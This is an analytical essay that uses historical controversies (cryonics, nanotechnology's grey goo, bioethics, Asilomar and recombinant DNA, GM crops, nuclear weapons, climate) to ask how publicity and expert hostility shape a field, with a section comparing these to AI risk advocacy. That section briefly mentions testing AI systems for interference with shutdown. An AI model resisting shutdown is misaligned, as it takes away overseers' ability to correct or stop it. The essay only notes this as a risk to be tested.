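Robert Ettinger, an American physics teacher, launched cryonics with a popular book, *The Prospect of Immortality* (1964), and cryonicists froze their first patient in 1967. The fullest history of their quarrel with cryobiologists is Mike Darwin's *Cold War* (1991). Darwin, a prominent cryonicist, calls himself one of the war's "generals" and warns readers that he is prejudiced. He relies heavily on private letters and conversations, so outsiders can't check much of what he reports.

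According to Darwin, relations between cryobiologists and cryonicists were fairly good at first. In 1968 a New York cryonics group telephoned the cryobiologist Arthur Rowe on the day it had to freeze its first person, and he gave it practical advice. Another cryobiologist, Armand Karow, accepted money from the group for his research on freezing rat hearts and wrote a column for its newsletter. Five cryobiologists were still on the cryonics societies' scientific advisory council in March 1969.

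Within about a year, colleagues had pressed all five to resign. Karow thought he later lost a place on the editorial board of *Cryobiology* because of his link with cryonics. Rowe became one of the sternest critics of cryonics, and often repeated a colleague's joke that reviving a frozen person would be like turning hamburger back into a cow. Darwin also says that the president of the Society for Cryobiology threatened a manufacturer of storage vessels with a boycott unless it stopped supplying cryonicists. His source is an anonymous manager at the company.

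The membership rule is much better documented, because it appears in the Society for Cryobiology's own *Bylaws* (1995) and not only in cryonicists' accounts. In September 1982 the Society adopted a bylaw that let its board, by a two-thirds vote, refuse or expel anyone who promoted "freezing deceased persons in anticipation of their reanimation". The members supported the rule, and the cryonicists' own magazine, *Cryonics* (1983), admitted that their vote "went heavily against us". In 1985 the board also refused to publish two abstracts by cryonicists on cooling dogs and replacing the dogs' blood, though neither had anything to do with freezing the dead.

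Darwin's history supports part of Muehlhauser's explanation. Members of the public often contacted cryobiologists about cryonics, and David Pegg, who worked on preserving organs for transplant, complained that the media ignored his research in favour of "cadaver freezers". But Darwin also says that cryonicists criticised cryobiologists only mildly until the mid-1980s. If so, the disparagement came after the exclusion. Darwin had an obvious reason to present his own side as the victim, though he is open, even proud, about how aggressive cryonicists later became.

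Publicity was not the only cause. One sympathetic cryobiologist blamed the new bylaw on a slide show that Darwin gave in 1981 to about 15 people at one of the Society's own meetings. This was outreach to experts, which cautious advocates usually recommend. It went badly because rumours spread that he had shown pictures of severed heads, and the Society's officers were alarmed at what a reporter might have made of it.

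Cryonicists were also charging people to be frozen. Some cryobiologists told them that the quarrel would end if they stopped freezing people and funded basic research instead. In 1979 the public learned that a cryonics society in California had let the bodies in its care thaw in a cemetery vault. Some cryobiologists also disliked the aim itself. The president who allegedly threatened the boycott had written in 1978 that the idea of preserving people by freezing was "mischievous in the extreme".

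The best evidence of the Society's motives is a letter from about 1986, in which one of its directors, Peter Mazur, asked its lawyer how to keep "body-freezers" out without being sued. He had no need to impress the public in a letter to a lawyer. He was concerned that their approach had no scientific validity, that the media paid attention to them, and that they took money from clients. He also feared that association with them would damage cryobiologists' careers and drive members away. Media attention was only one of his concerns, and it would have bothered him less if he had thought cryonics could work.

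The Society removed the rule in December 2017. In its 2018 statement, it says people are free to have themselves preserved, but calls the practice "an act of speculation or hope, not science". Cryonics remains tiny. Of the two main American organisations, Alcor reported more than 260 preserved patients by 2026, according to EBSCO, and the Cryonics Institute (2024) reported 264.

### Molecular nanotechnology and grey goo

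Eric Drexler, an American engineer, published a technical paper in 1981 on designing proteins as a step towards building molecular machines. His 1986 popular book *Engines of Creation* described "assemblers", machines small enough to bond atoms together in almost any stable pattern. They could build nearly anything the laws of nature allow, including more assemblers.

The book also explained how this might go wrong. If an assembler took 1,000 seconds to copy itself, and each copy did the same, the number of assemblers would double 36 times in ten hours, reaching about 69 billion. Drexler calculated that they would outweigh the Earth in less than two days if they didn't run out of raw materials first. A machine that could use living matter as raw material might therefore consume the whole biosphere. Drexler called this the "gray goo problem".

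Drexler meant this as a warning, but the scenario became better known than the rest of the book. The computer scientist Bill Joy repeated it in a 2000 *Wired* article, which Field later tested on AI experts. By 2004 Drexler was saying he wished he had never used the term. He and a colleague had just published a paper arguing that molecular manufacturing did not need self-copying machines, and that deliberate misuse was a bigger danger than a runaway accident.

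Drexler's most important critic was Richard Smalley, who had shared a Nobel Prize in Chemistry and had lobbied Congress for nanotechnology funding. In 2001 Smalley argued that assemblers were impossible for two reasons. To control a chemical reaction, an assembler would have to hold many atoms at once, and its "fingers", being made of atoms themselves, would be too fat to fit into the space. The fingers would also stick to the atoms they were holding and be unable to release them.

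In December 2003 *Chemical & Engineering News* published an exchange of letters between them. Drexler said he had never proposed such fingers, and that the ribosomes in every living cell assemble proteins precisely without them. Smalley agreed about ribosomes, but replied that they work in water and can't make steel or silicon chips. Drexler answered that his machines would work without water, by bringing reactive molecules together mechanically. Smalley said mechanical control alone could not make most reactions happen.

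Neither man had an experiment that could settle the matter, and Smalley ended by changing the subject. He had recently spoken to about 700 schoolchildren, and nearly half of the best essays they had written before his visit assumed that self-copying nanobots were possible. Most of those children were deeply worried. He accused Drexler and his allies of having "scared our children". Smalley wanted the public to support nanotechnology, so a frightening story from the person who had made the word famous was a serious nuisance to him.

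After newspapers reported in 2003 that Prince Charles was worried about grey goo, the British government asked the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering to study nanotechnology. Their 2004 report found no evidence in the peer-reviewed literature that nanoscale self-copying machines were possible. It gave far more space to a less dramatic danger, that very small particles might be toxic in ways that larger pieces of the same substance are not, and it recommended that regulators treat them as new chemicals. The scare about grey goo may therefore have helped to get the real risk of toxic particles examined.

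### Where the American money went

Muehlhauser writes that President Bush created the National Nanotechnology Initiative in 2003 and that its organisers largely excluded Drexler. The date is misleading, because President Clinton announced the initiative in January 2000, when the White House (2000) proposed raising federal spending on nanotechnology from $270 million to $497 million in a year. By May 2001, APS News' *A Call to Action on Nanotech Initiative* (2001) was already raising concerns about cuts to it. On 3 December 2003, Bush signed a law that gave the programme a statutory basis. The mistake is understandable, because the initiative's own website describes this law as having "officially created" it.

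The government had already been spending hundreds of millions of dollars a year on other work, mostly in chemistry and materials science, for about three years when the letters appeared in *Chemical & Engineering News*, two days before Bush signed the law. The timing of the letters therefore doesn't show that Smalley's attack lost Drexler the money. If scientists' hostility kept Drexler's ideas out, it had done so before this exchange, the most famous part of the quarrel.

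Officials probably rejected Drexler's ideas because few people could describe what they would do with a grant next year to build an assembler, as chemists could for their own research. They didn't reject the ideas simply for being remote, since the White House said in 2000 that many of the National Nanotechnology Initiative's own goals might take 20 years or more.

The 2003 law also required a study of whether "molecular self-assembly" is feasible for manufacturing. In self-assembly, molecules join up by themselves, as they do when a crystal grows. This was not quite the study Drexler's supporters wanted, because he proposed using machines to put the molecules in place. The expert committee examined his proposals anyway. Its 2006 report, *A Matter of Size*, concluded that nobody could reliably predict how well such systems would perform, and recommended funding experiments that might help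 to find out.

Some of the work continued under other names. In 2024 David Baker won half of the Nobel Prize in Chemistry for designing new proteins, which Drexler had suggested in 1981 as a starting point for molecular nanotechnology. Baker's work shows that some research can continue after a label once associated with it is discredited, although his proteins are not assemblers.

### Whether publicity was to blame

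Both fields might have stalled without any publicity, because both depend on claims that few scientists believe. Nobody has revived a frozen mammal. In 2023, researchers at the University of Minnesota transplanted rat kidneys stored at very low temperatures for up to 100 days, but a human brain is a much harder problem. Some scientists support cryonics, and the *Scientists’ Open Letter on Cryonics* calls it "a legitimate science-based endeavor". Still, a young cryobiologist would have had good reasons to avoid cryonics even if Ettinger had never written a popular book.

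The less likely cryonics and assemblers were to succeed in the first place, the less evidence their failure provides about the effects of publicity. Some invented numbers illustrate this. Suppose that a field with a doubtful central claim has a 90% chance of stalling anyway, and that early publicity, if it does harm, raises this to 95%. For someone who starts out 50% confident that publicity does harm, seeing two such fields stall multiplies the odds of harm by (0.95/0.90)², or about 1.11, and raises her confidence to 53%. If the claims had been sound, the chance of stalling might have been only 30%, or 60% with harmful publicity. Two failures would then multiply the odds by four and raise her confidence to 80%.

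Muehlhauser chose his cases mostly because they resembled AI risk as it was in 2016 and had good sources, not because they had failed. But he found the pattern by asking what two slow-growing fields had in common, and any two fields have something in common. A better test is whether other fields that did the same things also stalled, and his own study includes some that didn't stall.

One is law and economics, which analyses legal rules by their economic effects. Its early scholars were rude to scholars in other areas of law. One recalled colleagues studying family law for six weeks and then publishing articles saying that everyone in it was "100 percent wrong". Family lawyers replied that they were only 80% wrong. The approach was becoming part of mainstream legal scholarship by the 1980s, and by 1990 about 40% of American federal judges had attended one of its training seminars. Rudeness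 seems to do less harm when the rude people publish in their opponents' journals and have something useful to teach.

Popular books have also helped some movements. When a colleague of Muehlhauser's asked roughly 40 leaders of the animal welfare movement what had first drawn them in, more than half of those who replied mentioned Peter Singer's *Animal Liberation* (1975). This supports the argument that publicity brings recruits. However, an animal welfare campaign needs activists and donors but can do without the approval of the scientists or farmers it criticises.

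| Field | Sought a popular audience before doing much technical work | Criticised its neighbours | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cryonics | Yes | Mildly at first, according to Darwin | A few hundred patients and little research |
| Molecular nanotechnology | Mostly | Yes, according to Muehlhauser | Little funding under that name |
| Law and economics | No | Yes | Part of mainstream legal scholarship |
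| Bioethics | No | Yes | Took over the teaching of medical ethics |

The table is consistent with the idea that doing technical work first protects a field. But good ideas also make technical work easier to produce, and four cases are too few to separate the effect of early technical work from that of good ideas.

### Bioethics

Bioethics is Muehlhauser's most thorough case, and it shows that outsiders can succeed against the wishes of a powerful profession. Until the 1960s, American doctors were the accepted authorities on medical ethics, but they did little with that authority. The historian Robert Baker, whom Muehlhauser quotes, says that from 1903 until the 1970s the American Medical Association left ethical questions to each doctor's conscience. In 1972, none of the 94 medical schools that answered a survey required a course in medical ethics.

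Then heart transplants raised new questions about death and consent, and scandals revealed that some researchers had mistreated their patients. In the Tuskegee study, for example, doctors had left hundreds of black men with syphilis untreated for decades. Philosophers and theologians began to work on these problems full-time, and doctors resented it. When Senator Walter Mondale proposed a commission on medical ethics in 1968, Christiaan Barnard, who had performed the first human heart transplant, told him it would be "an insult to your doctors". Barnard's former teacher, Owen Wangensteen, said he couldn't see how theologians, lawyers or philosophers could help.

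This boundary work was as determined as the cryobiologists', but it failed. When courts and government commissions needed advice in the 1970s and 1980s, the bioethicists had already done research that most doctors had not. By 1984, 84% of medical schools required a course in medical ethics or bioethics, often taught from the bioethicists' textbook.

The effort was also cheap. Muehlhauser estimates that funders spent $10–20 million on bioethics from the late 1960s to the end of the 1970s and probably played a major part in transforming the field. They paid for work including research institutes, workshops, a journal and fellowships. One institute also made television programmes, so bioethics did not avoid the public, but it had scholars to appear on them. Muehlhauser thinks the funders were also lucky, because the scandals and court cases came at the right time.

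### How AI risk compares

AI risk resembles cryonics and molecular nanotechnology in some ways. Many of its early advocates wrote for the public from outside the related scientific field, and their central claim concerns machines that don't exist yet. The advocates need to recruit AI researchers, some of whom feel insulted by them. The argument often depends on a rapid, self-reinforcing process, as grey goo did, and a single frightening image can displace the careful version of the argument.

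The biggest difference is that chemists could dismiss grey goo by denying that anyone could build an assembler, while AI companies can't easily dismiss superintelligence this way when several say they are trying to build it. AI researchers can also test existing systems for some of the predicted behaviour, such as interfering with a shutdown. And if a critic like Hamilton asked for one practising expert willing to stake his reputation on the danger, advocates could name Geoffrey Hinton and many others. Cryonicists had sympathetic cryobiologists too, but most kept quiet to protect their careers.

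Cryonicists wanted cryobiologists to help them, and Drexler wanted chemists to build his machines, but many AI risk advocates want AI researchers to slow down, accept outside inspection or stop. In this respect they are more like the bioethicists, and they can expect the kind of answer Barnard gave Mondale. The advocates might succeed even if many AI researchers never like them, if governments and courts find them useful.

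But bioethicists were filling a gap, and it is not clear that AI risk advocates have one to fill. Baker points out that doctors' organisations in Europe, unlike those in America, never gave up medical ethics. The Royal Dutch Medical Association negotiated the rules on euthanasia directly with the legal authorities, and bioethicists had little say. AI companies already employ safety researchers and write their own safety policies, and most AI researchers in the 2024 survey wanted more safety research. If governments are satisfied with what the companies offer, independent advocates could end up like European bioethicists, respectable but seldom consulted.

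## Public debate over recombinant DNA, GM crops, nuclear weapons and climate

Bioethicists gained influence mostly by advising courts, commissions and medical schools. The arguments over recombinant DNA, genetically modified (GM) crops, nuclear weapons and climate change involved far more people, including some who could vote on what to do. Scientists gave the main early warnings about all of these issues except GM crops, where campaigners led the opposition and most scientists tried to reassure the public.

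### Scientists pause their own research

Recombinant DNA is made by joining DNA from different organisms. In 1971 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg was planning to put DNA from the virus SV40 into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. SV40 could make hamster cells grow uncontrollably, and a colleague, Robert Pollack, phoned him in alarm. According to *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* (Cobb, 2025), Berg dismissed the worry at first but gave up the experiment a few months later.

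By 1974 several laboratories were planning similar work. *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, a letter to *Science* by Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues (1974), asked scientists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. One kind might give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would link DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. The signatories acknowledged that they were judging "potential rather than demonstrated risk", since they had almost no data. Even so, everyone observed the moratorium, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. The nearest precedent cited in Time's *Doomsday* was from 1939, when a few physicists asked colleagues not to publish atomic data that might help Germany.

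In February 1975, about 150 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide whether to resume recombinant DNA experiments. Several lawyers and 16 journalists also attended. Most of the scientists agreed that the work should go ahead with precautions in proportion to the estimated risk. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) described four levels of containment, ranging from routine rules, such as not eating or smoking in the laboratory, to working behind airlocks and showering on the way out. The participants postponed a few experiments, such as cloning DNA from highly dangerous microbes. They expected to revise the rules, because their estimates of risk would be "difficult and intuitive at first".

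They also proposed using bacteria too weak to live outside a laboratory. When the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most of the research, issued guidelines in 1976, it required some experiments to use strains in which only about one bacterium in 100 million would survive in the environment. But a litre of dense culture can contain a trillion bacteria, so about 10,000 might still survive a spill. This helps to explain why the rules also covered the rooms people worked in and how much culture they could grow.

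Researchers could then test the danger directly. At the NIH, Wallace Rowe, Malcolm Martin and colleagues put the DNA of a mouse virus into weakened *E. coli* and gave the bacteria to mice. They reported in 1979 that the DNA in this form was far less infectious than the virus. The NIH substantially relaxed its guidelines that year. Congress had considered several bills to regulate the research but passed none.

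The National Library of Medicine presents all this as successful self-regulation. It says that the moratorium slowed research only briefly, that a standard set of rules then helped the work move forward safely, and that the scientists' efforts to act responsibly did much to calm the public. Two of the organisers, Berg and Singer, wrote in *The recombinant DNA controversy* (1995) that the meeting had begun "an exceptional era" for public discussion of science policy.

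### What Asilomar left out

Critics reply that the scientists agreed so readily because they had excluded the hardest questions. David Baltimore, one of the organisers, told the opening session that recombinant DNA might be the most potent technology yet for biological warfare, and that the meeting would not discuss that use. A working group had called for a treaty against military uses, but according to Cobb, the organisers left its statement out of their draft because some participants saw the issue as a philosophical question about free inquiry. The Soviet Union had already begun a secret programme to make weapons with the technique.

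The ethics of altering human beings also received less attention afterwards. *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks*, a history of the debate in Germany and the United States, finds that they were central in the early 1970s, but that by 1975–1977 American discussion had moved to accidental releases, regulation and the freedom of scientists.

The participants were a narrow group too. Berg seems to have picked most of them himself. Science for the People, a left-wing group that opposed letting scientists decide alone, sent a document that "most people just read and threw away", as the organiser Sydney Brenner recalled. None of its members attended, and one of them, Jonathan King, said that having a single left-winger among 150 people would have been "a set-up". The organisers had a motive for keeping control. *Trust in Science*, a study of a later moratorium on gene editing, quotes Berg as saying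 that researchers feared a public debate would bring "crippling restrictions".

The critics are right about the agenda, but a broader one might well have produced no agreement, and a sentence from 150 biologists would be very unlikely to have stopped the Soviet programme. Self-regulation worked best on laboratory accidents, which the participants understood and had good reason to prevent because they would have been the first to fall ill.

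Experts still disagree about whether insiders should govern a dangerous field. In interviews for *Global Catastrophic Risk and the Drivers of Scientist Attitudes Towards Policy*, an AI expert worried about putting "the foxes in charge of the chicken coop". A biotechnology expert said the trouble in that field was that "we can't get anyone else to govern us".

### The citizens of Cambridge

The public debate that Berg had feared began in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in 1976. Harvard University wanted to build a laboratory for fairly risky experiments, at the second-highest of the NIH's four levels. It had announced a public meeting in a local paper's classified advertisements, without mentioning recombinant DNA. Some Harvard biologists objected, and the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, then learned of the plan from a newspaper story. He enjoyed fighting the university and had once proposed paving over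 Harvard Yard for parking.

Vellucci called hearings and told the scientists to "refrain from using the alphabet" because most people present didn't understand their abbreviations, according to a transcript in MIT's *Hypothetical Risk*. Science for the People's *Current Opinion* reports that the city council voted 5–4 to halt the more dangerous experiments for three months. The council also set up a board of residents to review the research.

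Nobody in Cambridge had experience of an escaped recombinant organism. But opponents could make the danger feel local by naming places where one might turn up, without exaggerating how likely that was. *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025) describes how Science for the People warned that the laboratory's exhaust would blow towards a daycare centre. Vellucci talked about sewage overflowing into the Charles River, where he had seen millions of dead fish as a boy.

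The board included a nun who worked as a nurse, a clerk at a typewriter-ribbon company and a physician. None of them had done biological research, according to Cambridge Day. The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’* reports that they heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and deliberated for another 25. In January 1977 they agreed unanimously that the research could go ahead under rules slightly stricter than the NIH's. The council made almost all of their recommendations law, including a ban on experiments that needed the highest level of containment.

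Some scientists were still unhappy. Baltimore complained that the city prohibited work the NIH allowed, and wrote, "We need to be cloning now." Harvard's biologists had to borrow space in other laboratories until their own was ready. But the city had not stopped molecular biology, and lay people with time to question both sides had reached roughly the same conclusion as the experts.

In 1980 the biotechnology company Biogen was choosing a site for its American laboratory. It wanted to be near Harvard and MIT, but its managers also liked that Cambridge had settled its rules on recombinant DNA. One wrote that in Cambridge "the battle […] has been fought", whereas nobody knew what the neighbouring towns would do. Another firm, the Genetics Institute, tried Somerville, which had no rules, and faced 200 worried residents. The firm's co-founder offered to swallow anything the laboratory made. The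 firm gave up on the site and eventually moved to Cambridge.

When Biogen applied to expand in 1982, no citizens came to object. Banks and landlords later asked for proof that companies had passed the city's review, and by 2024 about 90 communities in the Boston area had their own rules. Scheffler concludes that local regulation helped the industry by making public opposition more predictable. He can't show that Boston's biotechnology firms would have done worse without it, since they also had two great universities nearby, and several Californian firms prospered after choosing towns with few rules. But the Cambridge case is evidence against the idea that public alarm about a speculative danger must ruin the science involved.

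### GM crops and "GM Nation?"

The British argument about GM crops began when the public already distrusted the government on food safety. Ministers had said for years that beef was safe despite an epidemic of "mad cow disease", then admitted in March 1996 that the disease had probably spread to people. Later that year American GM soya began arriving in Europe mixed with ordinary soya, so shoppers could not easily avoid it. Environmental groups warned about unknown effects on health and wildlife, newspapers wrote about "Frankenstein food", and by the end of 1999 the big supermarkets had removed GM ingredients from their own-brand products.

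The danger of GM crops to health was speculative, and most scientists thought it small. The danger to wildlife was easier to study, and the British government paid for large field trials. It also paid for a national debate, "GM Nation?", in the summer of 2003. According to Gaskell (2004), in *Science policy and society*, the official aim was to inform ministers about the public's views, "particularly at the grass roots level".

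Anyone could take part. McCarthy (2003) reported in *GM crops?* that there were 675 public meetings and more than 36,000 written responses over six weeks. More than half of participants said GM crops should never be introduced under any circumstances, according to a BBC story that the campaign site GMWatch reposted.

People who give up an evening to discuss GM crops are unlikely to be typical, however. Later that summer, interviewers put similar questions to a representative sample of 1,363 people. Ipsos' *GM Food* reports that 36% opposed GM food, 13% supported it and 39% did neither. About 85% thought too little was known about its long-term effects on health, but 56% agreed that GM crops could benefit people in developing countries. The survey confirmed that the British were uneasy and that opponents outnumbered supporters, but far fewer people had made up their minds than the debate had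 suggested.

The Agricultural Biotechnology Council, an industry body, claimed that campaign groups had orchestrated nearly 80% of the response forms. The debate's chairman, Malcolm Grant, rejected the claim, according to a press report in Açık Radyo's *GM crops?*.

The organisers had partly foreseen the difficulty, so they recruited 77 people who had not been active on the subject, gave them two weeks to look into it, and compared their views with those from the open meetings. The official report used these groups to argue that the general public did not have completely different values from an "activist minority". Two critics, Campbell and Townsend, questioned that inference. According to an Open University course on the debate, the organisers then put less weight on the comparison and more on how the groups' opinions had changed over the two weeks. This was sensible, because 77 people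 are too few to represent Britain.

The independent evaluators were also critical. They thought the organisers had written the final report too quickly and with too little money, and had analysed the findings in a "methodologically worrying" way, according to another article on GMWatch. They also thought ministers' statements had made people cynical about whether the debate would affect policy. Michael Meacher, environment minister until that summer, later called the exercise "parsimonious" in an Open University programme and said the government had not really wanted many people to take part. The House of Commons Environment, Food and Rural Affairs Committee's *Conduct of the GM public debate* was more favourable about the idea of the debate, which it called an innovative attempt.

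The field trials probably affected the decision at least as much as the debate did. In October 2003 researchers reported that the weedkillers used on GM beet and oilseed rape left less food for wildlife, while GM maize was better for wildlife than ordinary maize. The following March the government refused the beet and the rape and approved the maize with conditions. Bayer, which owned the maize, withdrew it within weeks, saying the conditions made it uneconomic. By then supermarkets had little reason to buy it, because they could satisfy worried customers with ordinary food at almost no extra cost.

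### The deficit model

Many scientists and companies blamed opposition to GM crops on ignorance. This view follows the deficit model, which assumes that people distrust a technology because they lack knowledge, and that more information will make them trust it. *The Public Understanding of Science*, a 1985 Royal Society report, had urged scientists to explain their work to the public, partly in the hope of winning support for it.

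The sociologist Brian Wynne gave the best-known reply in *Misunderstood Misunderstanding* (1992), a study of sheep farmers in Cumbria, in north-west England. In May 1986, rain deposited radioactive caesium there from the Chernobyl accident. Officials first said it would have no effect, but in June they banned farmers from moving or slaughtering their sheep and said the ban would last three weeks. They then extended it indefinitely, and the last restrictions ended in 2012. The scientists had assumed the soil would lock in the caesium, as clay does, but in the acid, peaty soil of the hills, plants kept absorbing it and the sheep kept eating it.

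The farmers understood sheep, though they knew little about caesium. When researchers penned some sheep in small plots to test whether a mineral would reduce contamination, farmers told them that hill sheep did badly in pens. The researchers later abandoned the experiment for that reason. Officials had also asked farmers to make quick decisions based on confident forecasts that turned out to be wrong. Many farmers suspected that some of the caesium had come from the nearby Sellafield nuclear plant. The authorities had been secretive about a fire there in 1957 that released radioactive material.

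Wynne argued that the farmers were judging the institutions as well as the science, and that this was reasonable. The physicists' confidence had helped destroy the farmers' trust, so teaching them more physics would not have restored it.

Surveys also count against the deficit model, though they don't refute it completely. Nick Allum and colleagues (2008) combined 193 surveys from 40 countries and found that people who knew more science had slightly more favourable attitudes to it. The correlation was about 0.08, so knowledge accounted for less than 1% of the variation in attitudes.

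Learning more about GM crops may even have made people warier. Times Higher Education's *Better public understanding of GMOs leads to greater scepticism, finds UK study* (2003) reported that attitudes hardened as people became more engaged. The headline goes too far, since those who attended meetings may have learned more because they were already opposed. The groups that met over two weeks are better evidence, because the organisers questioned the same people before and after. But there was no comparison group, and some participants also came to see more benefits, especially in medicine and for poor countries.

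Researchers then looked for alternatives to just informing people. Governments began to favour "public engagement", in which people discuss a technology with experts before ministers decide. But Rowe and colleagues (2005) report that few organisers have tested whether such exercises achieve anything. They helped evaluate "GM Nation?" and found that even its aims were hard to measure.

O'Donovan and colleagues think the same mistake is recurring with AI. They say some surveys of public attitudes to AI assume that ignorance and mistrust are problems for governments to manage. Campaigners can make a version of this mistake if they assume that everyone who understands a danger will act on it. Trippenbach and colleagues warn them that spreading the message about extinction more widely isn't enough.

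### Nuclear weapons: fear as a policy

Some of the scientists who built the atomic bomb were the first to campaign about it. In June 1945 a group in Chicago, led by James Franck, warned the American government that using the bomb on Japan without notice would start an arms race. The government kept their report secret. After the bombs destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki that August, scientists could speak more freely, and within months they founded a national federation and the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*.

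Many atomic scientists set out to frighten people. Harold Urey, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist, told readers of *Collier's* magazine in January 1946, "I write this to frighten you." That year the scientists helped to persuade Congress to put atomic energy under civilian rather than military control. They failed in their larger aim of putting it under international control, because the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on a plan.

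The historian Paul Boyer, in *By the Bomb's Early Light* (1985), argued that this campaign had an unintended effect. The scientists had taught Americans to dread the bomb and had offered world government or international control as the solution. When that hope collapsed, the dread remained and helped people who wanted to build more bombs than the Soviet Union. Boyer could not measure how much the scientists contributed, since Americans had other reasons to fear the Soviet Union by 1948. But the episode is a clear historical example of a warning that people could use to support an arms race.

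A later campaign concentrated on fallout, the radioactive dust from nuclear tests. In St Louis, scientists and volunteers collected hundreds of thousands of children's milk teeth and showed that radioactive strontium was building up in them. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned tests above ground and under water. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 had also frightened their leaders, so the campaign doesn't fully explain the treaty. The treaty dealt mainly with fallout, which had been the most tangible harm. It still allowed underground tests, and the United States carried out more tests after the treaty than before it.

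### The measured effects of "The Day After"

On 20 November 1983, about 100 million Americans watched *The Day After*, a television film about the effects of a nuclear war on ordinary people in Kansas and Missouri. Supporters of President Reagan's defence policy feared it would turn the public against nuclear weapons, and many peace campaigners hoped it would.

Trippenbach and colleagues cite *The Day After* as a film that succeeded in drawing attention to an issue and mobilising the public. Studies from the time suggest a more modest effect. In *Before and After The Day After*, William Adams and colleagues (1986) surveyed Americans shortly before and after the broadcast and found hardly any change in their opinions on nuclear policy. Janet Schofield and Mark Pavelchak (1985) reviewed several studies and concluded that the film affected viewers, but less dramatically than people had predicted.

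One reason may be that opinion had little room to change. Around 70% of Americans already told pollsters they supported a freeze on nuclear weapons, and about a million people had demonstrated in New York in June 1982. Reagan opposed the freeze but was re-elected in November 1984, a year after the broadcast, winning 49 of the 50 states, which suggests that large majorities can support a policy and still vote on other issues.

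The film may have had more effect on Reagan, who saw it at Camp David in October 1983 and wrote in his diary that it had left him "greatly depressed". Four years later he signed a treaty with the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev that abolished a whole class of missiles. The treaty is weak evidence of the film's influence, because Reagan had disliked nuclear weapons for years and Gorbachev's arrival in 1985 changed what was possible. Reagan also wrote that the film made him want "to have a deterrent", which meant keeping nuclear weapons, as well as to prevent a nuclear war.

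Trippenbach and colleagues consider whether the film undermines their view that people can't engage with extinction from AI, since nuclear war threatens humanity too. They answer that nuclear war was less abstract, because everyone had seen pictures of Hiroshima and Nagasaki and millions remembered the bombing of other cities in the Second World War. The distinction is fair, but few Americans had seen their own cities bombed. The film is set in the Midwest, and it may have made nuclear war vivid as Vellucci did recombinant DNA, by showing people what it would do to a place they recognised.

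### Climate: warnings without priority

Climate scientists had a good estimate of the danger decades before most voters took an interest. A panel of experts warned President Johnson about carbon dioxide in 1965. In 1979 another panel, under Jule Charney, estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the planet by 1.5–4.5°C, most probably about 3°C. The UN's Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change still gave 3°C as its best estimate in 2021. In June 1988 the NASA scientist James Hansen told a Senate committee that he was 99% sure the warming was not a natural variation, and the story made front pages.

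Yet in January 2023, after 35 years of publicity, climate change came 17th when Pew Research Center asked Americans which of 21 issues should be top priorities for the president and Congress. By then experts agreed, the evidence was overwhelming, and people could see some of the effects.

Part of the explanation is that some companies paid to keep people unsure. In *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway traced how a few well-connected physicists who had earlier helped the tobacco industry went on to question global warming. In 1998 a group convened by the American Petroleum Institute drafted a plan for the oil industry, in which victory would come when "average citizens" recognised "uncertainties in climate science". The companies' own scientists were less uncertain. Geoffrey Supran and colleagues (2023) compared ExxonMobil's internal projections from 1977 to 2003 with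 later temperatures and judged 63–83% of them accurate.

Progress on cutting emissions was slow even in countries where hardly any politician denied the science, so organised doubt can't fully explain it. Progress was also slow because cutting emissions meant changing how people heat homes, travel and make steel, while the benefits would go largely to people in other countries or in the future.

More scientific education would not obviously have helped either. Dan Kahan and colleagues (2012) tested 1,540 Americans and found that those who scored best on science and arithmetic were no more worried about climate change than the rest. They were more divided among themselves, because people with different political values used their skills to reach different conclusions. This is another result the deficit model would not predict.

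Campaigners have long argued about whether to frighten people. In *"Fear Won't Do It"*, Saffron O'Neill and Sophie Nicholson-Cole (2009) found in small British studies that alarming pictures caught people's attention but also made them feel powerless. In a much larger study of 59,440 people in 63 countries, Madalina Vlasceanu and colleagues (2024) compared 11 ways of presenting climate change with a control group.

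In one study, a gloomy message designed to arouse negative emotions increased people's willingness to share information on social media by about 12 percentage points, the study's largest effect. Having people write a letter to someone in a future generation increased support for climate policies the most, but only by about 3 points. Participants could also do a tedious task to pay for planting trees. No method, including the gloomy message, made them do more of it, and several made them do less.

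Al Gore's 2006 documentary *An Inconvenient Truth* had a similar success. Grant Jacobsen (2011) found that in the two months after its release, purchases of carbon offsets rose by about 50% in areas near cinemas that showed it, relative to other areas. Purchases are stronger evidence than survey answers, but he found little sign that the increase lasted.

Congress can pass climate legislation even when voters give the issue low priority. In 2022 it approved the largest American investment in clean energy so far, without any Republican votes, while most voters were more concerned about prices. Three years later a Republican Congress ended many of the law's subsidies early. One law proves little, but a policy that few voters rank highly is easier both to pass quietly and to reverse.

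### Where the cases conflict

| Case | Visible precedent | Cost of precaution | Expert agreement | Commercial interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–1979 | None | Low: a short delay and safer laboratories | Broad support for the pause, then for relaxing the rules | Slight at first |
| GM crops in Britain | None for the crops, but a recent food scandal | Low for shoppers, high for seed companies | Most scientists thought the food safe but were less sure about wildlife | Divided between seed companies and supermarkets |
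| Nuclear weapons | Hiroshima and Nagasaki | High if a rival keeps its weapons | Strong on the effects of war, weak on policy | Some, but governments decided |
| Climate change | Slight at first, now growing | Very high | Strong since the 1990s | Strong opposition from fossil-fuel companies |

Biologists stopped certain recombinant DNA experiments before anyone had been hurt, while governments built tens of thousands of nuclear warheads after seeing what two could do. This is the reverse of what we would expect if a visible precedent were the main thing that made people act. How much people stood to lose by taking precautions fits these cases better, since the biologists gave up a few months of work, whereas a country that disarmed alone might have lost its independence.

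Public concern doesn't consistently follow expert agreement either. Most scientists thought GM food was safe, but British shoppers rejected it. American voters gave climate change a low priority even though most scientists thought it dangerous. Experts seem to matter most when they can take the precaution themselves, as they did at Asilomar.

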